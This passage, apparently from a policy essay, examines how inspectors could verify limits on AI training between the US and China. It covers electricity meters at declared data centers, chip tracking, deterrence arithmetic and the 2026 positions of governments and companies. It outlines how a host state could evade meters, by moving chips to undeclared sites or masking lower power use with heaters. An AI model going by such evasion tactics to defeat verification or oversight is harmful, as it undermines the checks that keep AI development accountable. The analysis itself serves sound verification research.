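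The most serious objection is that a meter at a declared site cannot detect an undeclared one. The inspectors at Votkinsk could not have seen a second missile plant elsewhere either. But a missile plant is hard to hide from satellites, whereas a 10-megawatt data center can look like an ordinary warehouse with a large cooling system. Where the state runs the grid, inspectors also cannot rely on the utility's records to find it.

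Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the chips. Only a few companies can make them, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data center and check that it stays there. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Krawec favors a public database of news reports, company announcements, patents and shipping records, which researchers could build without any government's permission. He also suggests studying whether researchers could estimate a data center's energy use from thermal images.

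Meters at declared sites would help this effort modestly. Suppose a host secretly moved 10,000 of a site's 50,000 chips to an undeclared building. The declared site would use 20 megawatts less, and inspectors might ask why. The host could claim that business was slow, or hide the drop by running 20 megawatts of heaters, but a chip count would reveal the missing chips in either case. Neither the meters nor the count would detect chips that the host had never declared. China also makes its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to its factories as well as import records.

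Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography by which a state will be deterred from cheating secretly if the chance of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain. Suppose inspectors had only a 10 percent chance each month of finding a hidden site. Over a two-year training run, the chance would be 1 − 0.9^24, or about 92 percent. This assumes that each month's chance is independent, but a well-hidden site that escapes the first search may escape the rest for the same reason. A state that expected a decisive military advantage might also accept a high risk of being caught.

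### How ready governments and companies were in 2026

Some AI companies have begun to accept outside monitors, though not foreign governments' instruments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading company give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He called this the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable, and said Anthropic would do it. By November the company had begun working with such evaluators.

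People with an employee's access could learn far more than any electricity meter would reveal. But Amodei has in mind giving that access to organizations such as METR, an American research group that evaluates AI systems. A company's willingness to admit METR is weak evidence that its government would let it admit Chinese inspectors.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. A government would impose these duties on companies under its own laws. Amodei also wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports, and called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The News International's *Anthropic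 CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (December 2026) described Amodei as calling for a global pause, but the remark it quoted began with the condition "If there was a truly global, verifiable pause".

The American government preferred voluntary measures at home. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that in late September it announced an accord with six AI companies covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that President Trump had turned down cooperation with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The two governments are still in contact, however, and Amodei's November essay welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline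 could help during a dispute over a meter, but it would give neither side a right to inspect anything.

China's public statements have supported international AI governance in general terms. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that after Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt that governance, and called for open and inclusive development. His statement did not mention inspections. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) adds that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. That could mean domestic controls as easily as an international agreement.

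The export restrictions could make meters harder to negotiate. Krawec notes that the IAEA gives its members access to nuclear technology in return for complying with safeguards. An AI agreement could similarly give a state easier access to advanced chips if it let inspectors meter them. Amodei proposes cooperating on safety while still withholding the chips, so China would accept inspection without that reward. It might still agree if it feared uncontrolled AI enough, or if American data centers had to accept Chinese meters on the same terms.

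Researchers and advisers have gone further than governments. In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because nobody can yet reliably show outsiders how an advanced model works inside. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. In August the American think tank IFP recommended a smaller step, using the two countries' existing talks on AI to prepare verification measures. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm amodo, argues that verification technology could let both countries slow down without "having to naively trust one another".

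Harack and colleagues think states can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Sealed meters on the main supply would need less new technology, and engineers could test them before any treaty existed. Sandia, for example, started work on its trial portal in 1986, the year before the INF Treaty was signed. American and Chinese engineers could try to defeat each other's meters at a data center that held nothing secret.
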